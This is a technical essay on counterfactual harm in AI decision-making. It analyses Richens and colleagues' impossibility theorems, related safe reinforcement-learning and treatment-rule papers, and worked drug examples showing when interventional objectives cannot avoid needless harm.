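
harm(a, s, s′) = Σ P(S′_default = s* | a, s, s′) × max{0, R(default, s, s*) − R(a, s, s′)}

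This sum runs over the states s* that the default action might have led to, given what actually happened. The paper suggests depression treatment as an application, with the standard treatment rule as the default.

The formula compares rewards one step at a time, so it can miss delayed harm. Suppose a drug controls symptoms this month as well as the standard treatment does, but slowly damages the kidneys. The formula counts no harm this month. Next month, it compares the drug with the standard treatment for a patient whose kidneys are already damaged, so it doesn't count the earlier damage as harm then either. The damage still reduces the patient's later rewards, but λ never gives it extra weight. The formula also counts an operation as harmful if it makes a patient worse this month and better for years afterwards.

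### Vehicles that learn in a simulator

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) avoids the problem of delay by comparing outcomes over the whole future. A truck driving too fast may not hit anything for several seconds, so a one-step comparison would not connect the crash with the speed.

Vaskov and colleagues had a practical reason for using harm. A common way to train a safe agent is to keep increasing the penalty for breaking a safety rule until the agent obeys it. But if a crash is already unavoidable when some training runs begin, the penalty grows without limit and disrupts learning. They therefore penalise the agent only for violations that a default policy of braking as hard as possible would have avoided or made less severe. Because the agents train in a simulator, the program can replay the random noise from each step with the default policy in control. It does this for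 four or five steps and then uses a learned estimate of what would follow.

They tested ten training methods on two tasks, with 20,000 random starting positions in each. In one, a rover drives around a U-shaped corridor with uncertain friction, and in the other, a truck parks a trailer. Two of the methods limit counterfactual harm, one by its amount and the other by its probability. Another two compare only the agent's average violations with those of the default policy, so they don't require counterfactuals. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did harm, and how often it safely reached its goal from positions that the default policy could handle.

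| Training constraint | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Truck: harm | Truck: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Probability of harm | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |
| Average effect, by amount | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Average effect, by probability | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| Least harmful of the other six | 4% | 97% | 16% | 91% |

A different harm constraint did best on each task, beating the best average-effect method by only one percentage point for the rover and three for the truck. The published results tables have no margins of error. The extra calculations increased training time by 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck. The experiments show that harm-averse training is practical when a simulator supplies the counterfactuals. They don't test the impossibility theorem, because the agents did not face an outcome shift.

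### Patients whose counterfactuals nobody can replay

Medical records contain no such replay, so anyone who trains an agent on them must make an assumption about the joint distribution. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty for the harm rate, which is the probability that a patient does worse than under a reference treatment. For normally distributed outcomes, they calculate it as:

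harm rate = Φ((mean under reference − mean under action) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference between a patient's two potential outcomes. It depends on the correlation ρ between those outcomes, which the researcher has to choose because it can't be determined from the data. Alice's investment shows how much this choice can matter. For an option with a mean of $110 and a standard deviation of $100, the harm rate is zero if ρ = 1, as with the $10 trade, and 47% if ρ = 0, as with the swap.

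Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ. They applied their method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. An agent trained without the penalty had an average outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With three penalty weights and three values of ρ, the harm rate fell to between 0.065 and 0.130 (51% to 76% lower), and the outcome score fell to between 4.90 and 5.70 (6% to 19% lower). They say the penalty does not compromise effectiveness, which understates the larger drops in outcome score. They also report the same harm rate of 0.268 for the unpenalised agent at every ρ, although the formula depends on ρ, so the comparison between correlations is hard to interpret.

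In one simulation, a light penalty reduced the average amount of harm by 44% and the reward by only 2%. Raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 0.9 then cut the reward from 1.71 to 0.98 without further reducing the average harm. This may be because the penalty depends on how often harm occurs, not how severe it is.

Other researchers prepare for the worst joint distribution that the data allow, rather than choosing one. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) consider a single decision about whether to treat, with a gain of u_g for each patient whom treatment saves and a loss of u_l for each patient whom it kills. If u_g = 1 and u_l = 1 + λ, and treatment itself costs nothing, this is the harm-penalised utility. They choose the rule that minimises the largest possible shortfall against a comparison policy. When they applied this method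 to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommended rule varied substantially with the weight on harm and with the comparison policy (always using the procedure, never using it, or using it optimally).

Some methods set a cap on harm and then do as much good as possible within it. Li and colleagues show that this is closely related to penalising harm, since a policy that is optimal under a given penalty is also optimal under a cap equal to the harm it does. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, propose three strategies for enforcing a cap when the data only narrow the harm rate to a range. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) aims to keep the next patient's chance of ending up worse off than without treatment below a chosen limit. The paper points out that a cap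 alone is easy to satisfy. A doctor who treats a random 5% of patients cannot harm more than 5% of patients, but does little good.

Caps can also apply to software that advises people. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study systems that give a person a shortlist of answers and require them to choose from it. Such a system does harm when someone who would have answered correctly alone answers wrongly because of the shortlist. Using human predictions from two earlier experiments, they find a trade-off between limiting this harm and improving accuracy.

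Richens and colleagues also suggest that agents without a causal model could act cautiously by replacing the expected harm in V with the largest value compatible with the interventional distributions. Any action the agent then prefers to the default is sure to bring at least 1 + λ units of benefit per unit of harm. But in the medical example this upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments, since half of patients survive untreated and 20% die with either treatment. The agent would be indifferent between the treatments, although treatment 1 harms nobody, and it would give neither if λ were above 1.5.

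## Environments that no experiment can tell apart: the impossibility proof

An agent that assumes the largest harm compatible with the survival rates has no reason to prefer treatment 1 to treatment 2, although only treatment 2 harms anyone. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, for any interventional objective, there are environments in which an agent that maximises it may do needless harm. They construct environments that give the same results in every trial but differ in which of two actions is more harmful.

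### What the theorems say

An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least equal expected utility and less expected harm. Richens and colleagues call an objective strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximises it has some chance of taking such an action. An objective that gives a strictly harmful action and a harmless one the same top score is therefore strictly harmful, even if a particular agent happens to choose the harmless one.

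Both theorems concern outcome shifts, which change only how outcomes come about. For example, an allergy might become more common among some kinds of hospital patient, while the available drugs and the information in patients' records stay the same.

The theorems also assume that the user's utility is "outcome dependent" for certain actions, meaning that the best result of any one of them is better than the worst result of any other. This condition holds if survival is worth 1 and death 0 whatever the treatment, because the utility of every treatment then ranges from 0 to 1. It fails if the user would rather die with treatment than survive without it.

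Theorem 3 concerns agents that maximise the user's own utility. If the ranges of the default and one other action overlap in at least one context, there is an outcome shift after which expected utility is a strictly harmful objective.

Theorem 4 extends this to every interventional objective J, provided the ranges of the default action and two other actions overlap. For any fixed J, some outcome shift then makes J strictly harmful.

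A drug with no net effect on survival illustrates Theorem 3. Suppose half of patients survive without treatment and half survive with the drug, and the two outcomes are independent. Of every 100 patients, the drug then kills 25 who would have lived and saves 25 who would have died. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between treating and not treating, so it may prescribe the drug even though doing nothing would harm nobody.

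Theorem 3 always depends on a tie like this one. A strictly harmful action must have an alternative with at least equal utility, so an agent that maximises utility can take the harmful action only when the two utilities are equal. A designer could break the tie in this example by adding a tiny bonus for doing nothing.

The bonus shows why Theorem 4 needs two actions besides the default. When the only options are the default and one drug, an objective can avoid harm by always favouring the default, which never counts as harmful. With two actions that can both do harm, a shift can reverse which of them does more, and this lets the proof rule out every objective.

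### Three environments with the same trial results

Suppose half of patients survive a disease without treatment, and 80% survive with either drug A or drug B. No treatment is the default, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The agent has to choose one of the drugs. (If it could also choose the default, it could avoid all harm by never treating anyone.)

Let h be the expected harm of drug A, which is the share of patients who would live without treatment and die with the drug. The survival rates then fix the other three shares:

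would live either way: 0.5 − h

would die without treatment and live with drug A: 0.3 + h

would die either way: 0.2 − h

None of these can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The table shows three environments, where h is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Drug B has a harm of 0.10 in all three.

| Without treatment, then with the drug | Drug A, low-harm environment | Drug A, middle environment | Drug A, high-harm environment | Drug B, all three |
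|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, dies (harmed) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Lives, lives | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Dies, lives (benefits) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Dies, dies | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Survival without treatment** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| **Survival with the drug** | **0.80** | **0.80** | **0.80** | **0.80** |

In a simple model that produces these numbers, each drug kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it and cures everyone else. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated. In the low-harm environment, 10% of robust patients and 30% of the others are allergic to drug A. In the middle environment, 20% of each group are allergic to it. In the high-harm environment, 30% of robust patients and 10% of the others are. The allergy to drug B is independent of everything else. Moving from one environment to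 another is an outcome shift, because it changes only the hidden traits that determine who survives.

Multiplying each share for drug A by 0.8 for patients who would live with drug B, and by 0.2 for those who would die with it, gives the joint distribution of all three potential outcomes. In the low-harm environment, for example, 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of patients would live untreated and die with either drug.

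A randomised trial with three arms gives survival rates of 50%, 80% and 80% in every environment, however many patients take part. But drug A is less harmful than the other drug in the low-harm environment and more harmful in the high-harm environment.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example in which treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in two groups of patients. The treatment saves 20% of patients and harms none in one group, while in the other it saves 50% and harms 30%.

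### Why every objective fails in one of them

An interventional objective with a fixed J gives the two drugs these scores:

score of drug A = 0.8 × J(A, survival) + 0.2 × J(A, death)

score of drug B = 0.8 × J(B, survival) + 0.2 × J(B, death)

The right-hand side is the same across the environments, so the scores are too. If drug A scores higher, the agent prescribes it everywhere, including the high-harm environment, where drug B would save as many patients and harm 10% instead of 15%. If drug B scores higher, the agent prescribes it even in the low-harm environment, where drug A would harm only 5%. In either case, the agent takes a strictly harmful action in one environment.

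If the scores are equal, the agent has to break the tie. Always choosing the same drug fails as before, and tossing a coin gives the agent a 50% chance of choosing the more harmful drug, whether the environment is low-harm or high-harm.

The harm-penalised utility avoids this because its penalty changes with the environment. With a harm aversion of 1, drug B scores 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.70 in every environment. Drug A scores 0.75 in the low-harm environment, 0.70 in the middle one and 0.65 in the high-harm one. An agent that knows the true causal model therefore chooses drug A in the low-harm environment and drug B in the high-harm one.

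### Variance penalties and other rules

The argument applies to any rule that receives the interventional distributions of the available actions and returns a choice, or a probability for each choice, not only to rules that average a fixed J. Such a rule receives the same distributions in all three environments, so it returns the same answer in each.

The argument also covers variance penalties, although they fall outside the paper's definition of a factual objective. The variance of survival is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both drugs in every environment, so no weight on the variance can make the agent switch drugs when the harm changes. The same argument applies to rules that maximise the median outcome, guard against the worst outcomes, or compare each drug's average with the default's.

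Wu and Wang sort causal quantities by the information they require, which helps show where the argument stops applying. The effect of a treatment on the median outcome requires only the distribution of outcomes under each action, so the impossibility proof applies to a rule that uses it. The average effect on the 20% of patients whom a treatment affects worst depends on how each patient would have fared otherwise. For drug A, this effect is −0.25 in the low-harm environment, −0.5 in the middle one and −0.75 in the high-harm one, while for drug B it is always −0.5. A rule that correctly calculated this effect could therefore choose differently in different environments.

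### The general proof

The published proof does for arbitrary utilities what the table does for survival. It relies on three lemmas.

By Lemma 1, for any set of outcome distributions, one for each action, there is a structural causal model that produces them and makes the potential outcomes independent. The model has a separate, independent noise variable for each action, drawn from that action's outcome distribution, and the outcome is the value of the chosen action's variable. A patient's outcome under one action therefore gives no information about their outcome under another. The middle environment is a model of this kind.

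Lemma 2 changes how one action's outcomes relate to the default's. The proof allows only two outcomes for each action, the best and the worst, which we can write as 1 and 0. For an action a, it adds a number φ to the joint probabilities where the two outcomes match and subtracts φ where they differ:

P(Y_default = i, Y_a = j) = P(Y_default = i) × P(Y_a = j) + φ, if i = j

P(Y_default = i, Y_a = j) = P(Y_default = i) × P(Y_a = j) − φ, if i ≠ j

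φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign for each outcome of the default, and likewise for each outcome of the action, so all the interventional distributions stay the same. Only the harm and benefit of this action change.

In the survival example, the harm is 0.5 × 0.2 − φ = 0.10 − φ. Setting φ to 0.05 gives the low-harm environment, and setting it to −0.05 gives the high-harm one. The probabilities stay non-negative as long as φ is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the harm again ranges from 0 to 0.2.

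The printed lemma has a sign error here. Its argument shows that raising φ lowers the harm, but the stated conclusion is the opposite, so the labels of the more harmful and less harmful environments need to be swapped. The theorem is unaffected because its proof needs only one environment of each kind, however they are labeled.

With other utilities, let the default lead to a utility of H₀ or L₀ and the action to H or L, with H the higher value in each pair. Changing φ then changes the expected harm by φ times:

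max{0, L₀ − L} + max{0, H₀ − H} − (H₀ − L)

This is negative whenever the two ranges overlap and each action's utility varies with the outcome. For example, if the first two terms are both positive, the expression simplifies to L₀ − H, which is negative because the action's best result is better than the default's worst.

Lemma 3 states that the default has no expected harm in any environment, because it is compared with itself.

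The proof of Theorem 4 starts with outcome probabilities that give the default and the two other actions the same expected utility. Such probabilities exist because the actions' ranges of expected utility overlap. Lemma 1 then gives a model with independent outcomes. If the two non-default actions are equally harmful in that model, Lemma 2 gives one environment where the harm of one of them is higher and another where it is lower. The rest of the argument is the same as for drugs A and B.

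The two actions always start out equally harmful when utility depends only on the outcome, as with survival. When utility also depends on the action, one action may start out more harmful than the other, and the proof then mixes the more harmful one with the default. Suppose patients end up with a quality of life of 0.75 or 0.25 without treatment, 0.75 or 0.25 with drug B, and 1 or 0 with drug A. Each result has a probability of 1/2, so all three options average 0.5. If the outcomes are independent, the expected harm is 0.25 for drug A and 0.125 for drug B.

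A policy that tosses a coin to choose between drug A and no treatment also averages 0.5. Because the default does no harm, the policy's harm is half of drug A's, or 0.125. Setting φ to 0.1 or −0.1 changes drug A's harm to 0.20 or 0.30, and the policy's to 0.10 or 0.15. An agent that must choose between this policy and drug B is therefore in the same position as before.

### A gap when the default's value is fixed

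The proof requires the default's utility to vary with the outcome, but overlapping ranges do not guarantee this. Suppose an investor's default is to keep $80 in cash, which is worth $80 to her whatever the market does. The alternatives are two investments that could each return more or less than $80. The ranges overlap, so the published condition holds even though the default's utility does not vary.

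But in this case nobody needs a counterfactual to measure harm. The default would always have left her with $80, so the harm is the amount by which her return falls short of that. A designer can use this objective:

J = U − λ × max{0, 80 − U}

This J is a fixed function of the action and the outcome, and its average always equals the expected harm-penalised utility. By Theorem 2, J is not strictly harmful in any environment, so Theorem 4 as stated is false for this investor. Requiring the default action's utility to depend on the outcome fixes this. Most medical examples meet this requirement, since untreated patients may live or die.

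The Causal Hierarchy Theorem is too weak to prove Theorem 4. As *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes, it implies only that models that give the same results for every intervention can generally differ on some counterfactual. Theorem 4 requires them to differ on harm by enough to reverse the order of two equally useful actions. The example of the investor with cash shows that this can be impossible even when other counterfactuals remain uncertain.

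### Why retraining does not help

Richens and colleagues argue that a safe agent should at least be able to retrain in a new environment without a new objective. Theorem 4 allows this retraining. The agent can collect unlimited data after the shift and find the policy that maximises J, but J and the data together still don't determine which drug is more harmful.

If an agent learns to prescribe drug B in the high-harm environment and the environment then shifts to the low-harm one, every survival rate stays the same, so retraining produces the same policy. A hospital monitoring survival would not notice the change either, because 80% of patients on drug B would still survive.

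If the two drugs originally had different survival rates, the proof first changes the rates to make the expected utilities equal. The hospital could detect this shift, but it couldn't tell from the new rates which of the three environments it is now in.

### Human feedback as a fixed reward

Developers often train an agent on human ratings of its behaviour instead of writing down its objective. They fit a reward model that predicts the ratings, then train the agent to maximise the predicted rating. If the raters care about harm, the reward model may reflect this without calculating any counterfactuals itself.

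The three environments show how this can work at first and then fail. Suppose clinicians in the high-harm environment give 1 point for each survival. For a death, they deduct the probability that the patient would have lived untreated, which they might estimate from autopsies that reveal which patients were robust. Of every 100 patients given drug A, 20 die, and 15 of those would have lived untreated, so the average rating for a death after drug A is −0.75. For a death after drug B, the average is −0.5.

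A reward model fitted to these ratings scores drug A at 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 and drug B at 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the agent correctly prescribes drug B. After a shift to the low-harm environment, only 5 of the 20 patients who die after drug A would have lived untreated, so the average rating for these deaths should now be −0.25. But the reward model still predicts −0.75, so the agent keeps prescribing drug B and harms twice as many patients as it would with drug A.

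Richens and colleagues describe an assistant of this kind that manages a patient's health. It receives feedback from the patient and clinicians, who penalise actions that turn out worse than standard treatment would have. Richens and colleagues conclude that the assistant's best policy is strictly harmful in at least one environment, even if the assistant trains there until it stops improving.

This conclusion depends on the reward model staying fixed. If the clinicians keep examining deaths and the developers keep refitting the model, J changes with the environment, and the theorem no longer applies to the system as a whole. The clinicians then do the counterfactual reasoning when they make their judgements. A developer could also treat each new rating as part of the outcome, so that a shift in harm would show up in the agent's data. Theorem 4 would still guarantee that a damaging shift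 exists, but the ratings would not reveal it.

Raters who see only which drug a patient took and whether the patient lived cannot tell the environments apart any better than the agent can. Collecting ratings from more such raters would make the reward model more precise, but would not help it distinguish the environments.

### What a harm-averse agent has to know

The same argument applies to agents that estimate counterfactual harm from trial data by assuming how potential outcomes are related. Wu and Wang note that when outcomes have two possible values, the trial data and the correlation between potential outcomes are enough to calculate the harm. For drug A, this correlation is 0.25 in the low-harm environment, 0 in the middle one and −0.25 in the high-harm one.

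An agent that always assumes a correlation of 0 calculates a harm of 0.10 for both drugs in all three environments. It subtracts a penalty for harm, but its choice still depends only on the interventional distributions, so it fails in the same way as the others.

Li and colleagues' method carries this risk because the researcher chooses the correlation that determines the harm penalty. If the true correlation changes but the recorded outcomes look the same, retraining with the original correlation produces the same policy. Trying several correlations, as they advise, would at least show that the choice between drugs A and B depends on an assumption.

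Theorem 2's guarantee therefore holds only for an agent that knows enough about the true joint distribution to calculate harm. A better algorithm or a larger trial of the same kind cannot provide this knowledge.

The impossibility proof supports part of Sawant and Stensrud's objection that counterfactual harm relies on untestable assumptions. If every trial gives the same results in the low-harm and high-harm environments, no trial can confirm that a harm-averse agent chose the right drug. The proof shows that avoiding harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, requires knowledge that these trials can't provide, but it doesn't show that anyone can obtain that knowledge.

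### Whether a better experiment could help

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a complete account of which counterfactual probabilities experiments can determine. Experiments cannot determine the joint probability of a person's outcomes under two different treatments unless researchers add an assumption such as monotonicity, which rules out effects in one direction.

In an example about diabetes, *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) calls the assumption that exercise never causes the disease "no harm."

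Some counterfactual quantities can be measured with an unusual kind of experiment. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study systems where different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input. For example, two officials might review the same job application, one with the applicant's real name and the other with a false one. But to observe harm directly, a doctor would have to both give a patient a drug and withhold it, and see both results in the same patient.

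Recording more about each patient is more promising. If doctors could test for robustness before treatment, they would find that survival among robust patients taking drug A was 90% in the low-harm environment, 80% in the middle one and 70% in the high-harm one. Since all robust patients would live without treatment, every death among them is a harm. A trial that recorded robustness would therefore distinguish the environments. Robustness would become part of the context, and an agent could use it to decide whom to treat.

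A less informative test narrows the range of possible harm but doesn't determine the exact amount. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest limits that researchers can place on the share of people a treatment harms, using everything they measured before treatment. Suppose a blood test splits patients into two equal groups. Without treatment, 90% of one group and 10% of the other survive. With drug A, 80% of each group survive. In the healthier group, the drug harms at least 10% of patients, because survival falls from 90% to 80%, and it can harm at most the 20% who die. In the other group, it can harm between 0 and 10%.

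Averaging over the groups gives a range of 5% to 15% with the blood test, compared with 0% to 20% without it, but the low-harm and high-harm environments both remain possible.

### How likely the shifts are, and how much harm they allow

Theorem 4 states that a damaging shift exists for every objective, but not how often one occurs. The independent outcomes in Lemma 1 make the proof easier but are often unrealistic. Healthier patients, for example, tend to do better with or without treatment, and Wu and Wang report that it is often reasonable to assume a positive association between potential outcomes.

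This assumption would rule out the high-harm environment, because it limits each drug to harming at most 10% of patients. But the proof would still work with smaller numbers. If drug B harms 5% of patients, drug A could harm 2% in one environment and 8% in another, and the associations would remain positive. Only a much stronger assumption, such as one that neither drug ever harms anyone, removes the problem entirely.

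Two drugs may also seem unlikely to have exactly the same survival rate. This matters for an agent that maximises survival. If 81% of patients survive with drug A and 80% with drug B, the agent prescribes drug A. That choice is not strictly harmful, however many patients drug A harms, because drug B saves fewer.

The agent trained on clinicians' ratings can choose the worse drug even without such a coincidence. Suppose drug A's survival rate in the low-harm environment rises to 82%, and it still harms only 5% of patients. The reward model scores it 0.82 − 0.18 × 0.75 = 0.685, which is below drug B's 0.70. The agent therefore prescribes drug B, which saves fewer patients and harms more of them. The fixed penalty for deaths after drug A causes this error, although it makes the agent safer in another environment.

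The theorem sets no minimum on the extra harm either. A difference of one patient in a million would be enough to make an action strictly harmful. In the three environments, the wrong choice harms an extra 5 patients in 100. With the same survival rates, the difference could be as large as 20 in 100, if one drug harmed everyone who died after taking it and the other harmed nobody. If 99% of patients survived with either drug, the difference could be at most 1 in 100, because a drug cannot harm more patients than die after taking it.

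The theorem also does not imply that all interventional objectives are equally bad. Suppose a developer expects nine in ten hospitals to resemble the high-harm environment and the rest to resemble the low-harm one. The developer would then expect an agent whose objective always favours drug B to choose the less harmful drug in nine in ten hospitals, compared with one in ten if the objective always favours drug A.

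## When the default is an option: ignoring harm or refusing benefits

An agent that must prescribe either drug A or drug B always risks picking the more harmful one. But doctors can usually decline to treat, and an agent with the same option, which the published proof does not cover, can avoid this risk by declining. It then also has to give up treatments that would help.

### An agent that never leaves the default

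Under the definition in *Counterfactual Harm*, an objective that gives one point for the default action and zero for any other is a factual objective. An agent that maximises it always takes the default, which has no expected harm. An action is strictly harmful only if some alternative does less harm, so this agent never takes a strictly harmful action, whatever the outcome shift.

A utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death meets the condition of Theorem 4, so this objective is a counterexample to the theorem as worded. Requiring the default's utility to vary dealt with the investor who keeps her cash, but it doesn't help here because untreated patients may live or die.

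The proof does not cover this objective because the agent in it can never simply take the default. The proof requires a safe objective to rank the two drugs differently in the low-harm and high-harm environments, but an agent that prescribes neither drug has no need to rank them. If one drug starts out more harmful, the proof explicitly restricts the agent to the less harmful drug and a mixture of the other drug with the default, but this restriction removes an option and so is not an outcome shift.

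The gap is narrow, at least when utility is survival. Suppose J scores survival with drug A above death without treatment. A shift can then make almost all untreated patients die and almost all treated patients survive, at the same rate for both drugs. The agent then prefers drug A to the default, so it prescribes one of the drugs. A further shift can make that drug the more harmful of the two. The same argument applies whenever some result of either drug scores above some result of the default. An objective can therefore escape the argument only if the default's worst result scores at least as high as the best result of either drug. Such an objective never favours a drug over the default, even one that cures every patient of an otherwise fatal disease.

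Beckers and colleagues noticed the same feature of the definition, but they were criticising the choice of default, not Theorem 4. If doctors treat no patients, they write, "we end up harming nobody!" They add that not treating would then be preferable to treatment 2, contrary to medical practice. An agent that only minimises harm would have that preference. But an agent that maximises harm-penalised utility gets 0.8 − 0.1λ from treatment 2 and 0.5 from no treatment, so it prefers treatment 2 when λ is below 3.

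A default can be unsafe even though its measured harm is zero. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the same three authors describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine to a patient, who then suffers a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original condition. If the medicine is the default because clinical guidelines recommend it, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that "no treatment" is the natural baseline for such a case. But an agent built to follow the guidelines whatever happened would keep prescribing the medicine even if a shift made it deadly, and its harm would still be zero by the measure its designer chose.

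### The price of avoiding strictly harmful choices

Now suppose an agent can choose no treatment, drug A or drug B. The survival rate is 50% without treatment and 80% with either drug. The agent sees only trial results, so it must choose each option with the same probability in the low-harm and high-harm environments. Let q be the probability that it leaves a patient untreated.

The strictly harmful choice is drug B in the low-harm environment and drug A in the high-harm one. An agent that leaves patients untreated with probability q prescribes one of the two drugs with probability 1 − q, so in at least one environment its chance of making the strictly harmful choice is at least (1 − q)/2. Leaving patients untreated also means 30q fewer survivors in every 100.

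| Share of patients left untreated | Survivors lost per 100 | Chance of a strictly harmful choice in the worse environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | at least 50% |
| 10% | 3 | at least 45% |
| 50% | 15 | at least 25% |
| 100% | 30 | 0% |

To rule out a strictly harmful choice in both environments, the agent must never treat anyone, so 30 more patients in every 100 die.

Refusing is hardest to defend when a drug harms nobody. Drug A could be such a drug, because its survival rates are consistent with a population in which, of every 100 patients, 50 would live either way, 30 would live only if treated, and 20 would die either way. An agent that knew this was the case would prescribe drug A however harm-averse it was. But an agent that knows only the survival rates cannot tell whether the drug harms nobody and saves 30 patients or harms 20 and saves 50.

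### When there is only one treatment

When there is only one alternative to the default, such as a treatment, an agent can avoid both problems without any counterfactual knowledge. It treats if treatment has higher expected utility than the default, and takes the default otherwise, including when the two are equal. If it treats, the default has lower expected utility, so treating is not strictly harmful. If it takes the default, it does no harm and loses no expected utility.

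Maximising a fixed J does not quite match this rule. With a small bonus for the default, the agent would break ties correctly, but it would also refuse any treatment whose net gain is smaller than the bonus.

The rule works because "strictly harmful" is a lenient standard. No action meets it if the action is more useful than every alternative. A patient with a fixed harm aversion λ may want a stricter standard. Suppose drug A is the only treatment and λ is 3. The harm-penalised utility of the drug is 0.8 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.65 in the low-harm environment and 0.8 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.35 in the high-harm one, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. The patient should take the drug in the low-harm environment and refuse it in the high-harm one, but the trial results are the same in both.

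A more general theorem in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) explains why. It concerns losses that can depend on all of a person's potential outcomes. Such a loss is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and a single potential outcome, plus a term that does not depend on the decision. The theorem states that ideal trial data determine the difference in average loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive.

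Harm-penalised utility fails this test for any positive λ. If survival has utility 1, failing to treat a patient whom the drug would save reduces utility by 1, while treating a patient whom it kills reduces utility by 1 + λ. By Koch and Imai's condition, the loss is additive only if these two reductions are equal, that is, only if λ is zero. For example, if we replace one patient who would live either way and one who would die either way with one whom the drug saves and one whom it kills, the survival rates stay the same. But treating the new pair gains 1 and loses 1 + λ, so treatment becomes worse by λ.

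Additive losses can still reflect some of what would have happened under a different decision. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention until trial. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. Data on released arrestees show how often this happens, so the regret can enter an additive loss. The judge may also want an extra penalty for releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two potential outcomes for the same person, and the data do not determine its average.

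With only two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss that depends only on the chosen action and its outcome, but with three options it may not. In the judge's case, the choice between supervision and detention can depend on how many arrestees would have stayed out of trouble if released, which an ordinary loss for those two options leaves out. Additive losses are therefore more flexible than a fixed J. But they still rank actions using only interventional distributions, so they give the same ranking in the low-harm and high-harm environments.

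### When the drugs do not tie

The claim about strictly harmful choices relies on the two drugs having the same survival rate. If drug A saves 81% of patients and drug B 80%, an agent can avoid strictly harmful choices by always prescribing drug A.

For a patient with a fixed harm aversion, however, the problem remains. Let drug B harm 10% of patients, and let drug A harm 5% in the low-harm environment and 15% in the high-harm one. All of these figures are compatible with the survival rates, since drug A can harm at most the 19% who die after taking it. In the high-harm environment, the difference in harm-penalised utility is:

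drug A − drug B = (0.81 − 0.15λ) − (0.80 − 0.10λ) = 0.01 − 0.05λ

This is negative once λ exceeds 0.2, so drug B becomes the better choice. In the low-harm environment, drug A saves more patients and harms fewer, so it is better at any λ. With λ = 1, the scores are as follows.

| | Low-harm environment | High-harm environment |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Drug B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| No treatment | 0.50 | 0.50 |

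The trial results are again the same in both environments, so no rule based on them can make the right choice in each. The default of no treatment doesn't solve this, because it is the worst option in both. Both points hold for every λ between 0.2 and about 2.07. Drug B remains the best choice in the high-harm environment up to λ = 3. Between 3 and 6.2, the right choice there is no treatment, while drug A remains right in the low-harm environment. No treatment is the right choice in both environments only above 6.2.

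The drugs' survival rates can also be much further apart. With λ = 1 and drug B saving 80% of patients, the survival rates do not determine how the drugs rank until drug A saves 90%. At that point, drug A can harm at most 10% of patients, so it scores at least 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Drug B cannot score more than 0.80 even if it harms nobody.

Choosing the wrong drug is less bad here than refusing to treat. At λ = 1, always prescribing drug A scores 0.04 below the best choice in the high-harm environment, and always prescribing drug B scores 0.06 below it in the low-harm one. Never treating scores 0.20 below the best choice in the high-harm environment and 0.26 below it in the low-harm one. A designer who has only trial results and a moderate aversion to harm would do better to let the agent guess between the drugs than to keep it from treating anyone.

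### Penalising the largest harm the data allow

An agent that lacks a causal model can fall back on the cautious rule that Richens and colleagues suggest, which penalises the largest harm compatible with the interventional distributions. When utility is survival, the limit is:

expected harm of a ≤ min{P(Y_0 = 1), P(Y_a = 0)}

For both treatments in the opening example, the bound is min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2. (The paper's next formula, for the harm once a patient has died, has a ratio upside down. As printed, it would limit the expected harm of treatment 2 to 0.08, below the true figure of 0.1.)

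The cautious agent scores each treatment at 0.8 − 0.2λ and no treatment at 0.5, so it stops treating when λ exceeds 1.5. At the upper bound, out of every 100 patients, a treatment would kill 20 who would otherwise have lived and save 50 who would otherwise have died. That is 2.5 units of benefit per unit of harm, the minimum an agent with λ = 1.5 requires.

An agent that knows the true causal model always prefers treatment 1 to no treatment, and it refuses treatment 2 only when λ is above 3. The table shows whether each agent prefers a treatment to the default.

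| Harm aversion | True harm: treatment 1 | True harm: treatment 2 | Largest possible harm: either treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Above 3 | yes | no | no |

The cautious agent can thus ignore harm or refuse benefits. Below 1.5, it is indifferent between the treatments and may choose treatment 2, which is strictly harmful. Above 1.5, it refuses treatment 1, so 30 of every 100 patients die when it could have saved them without harming anyone.

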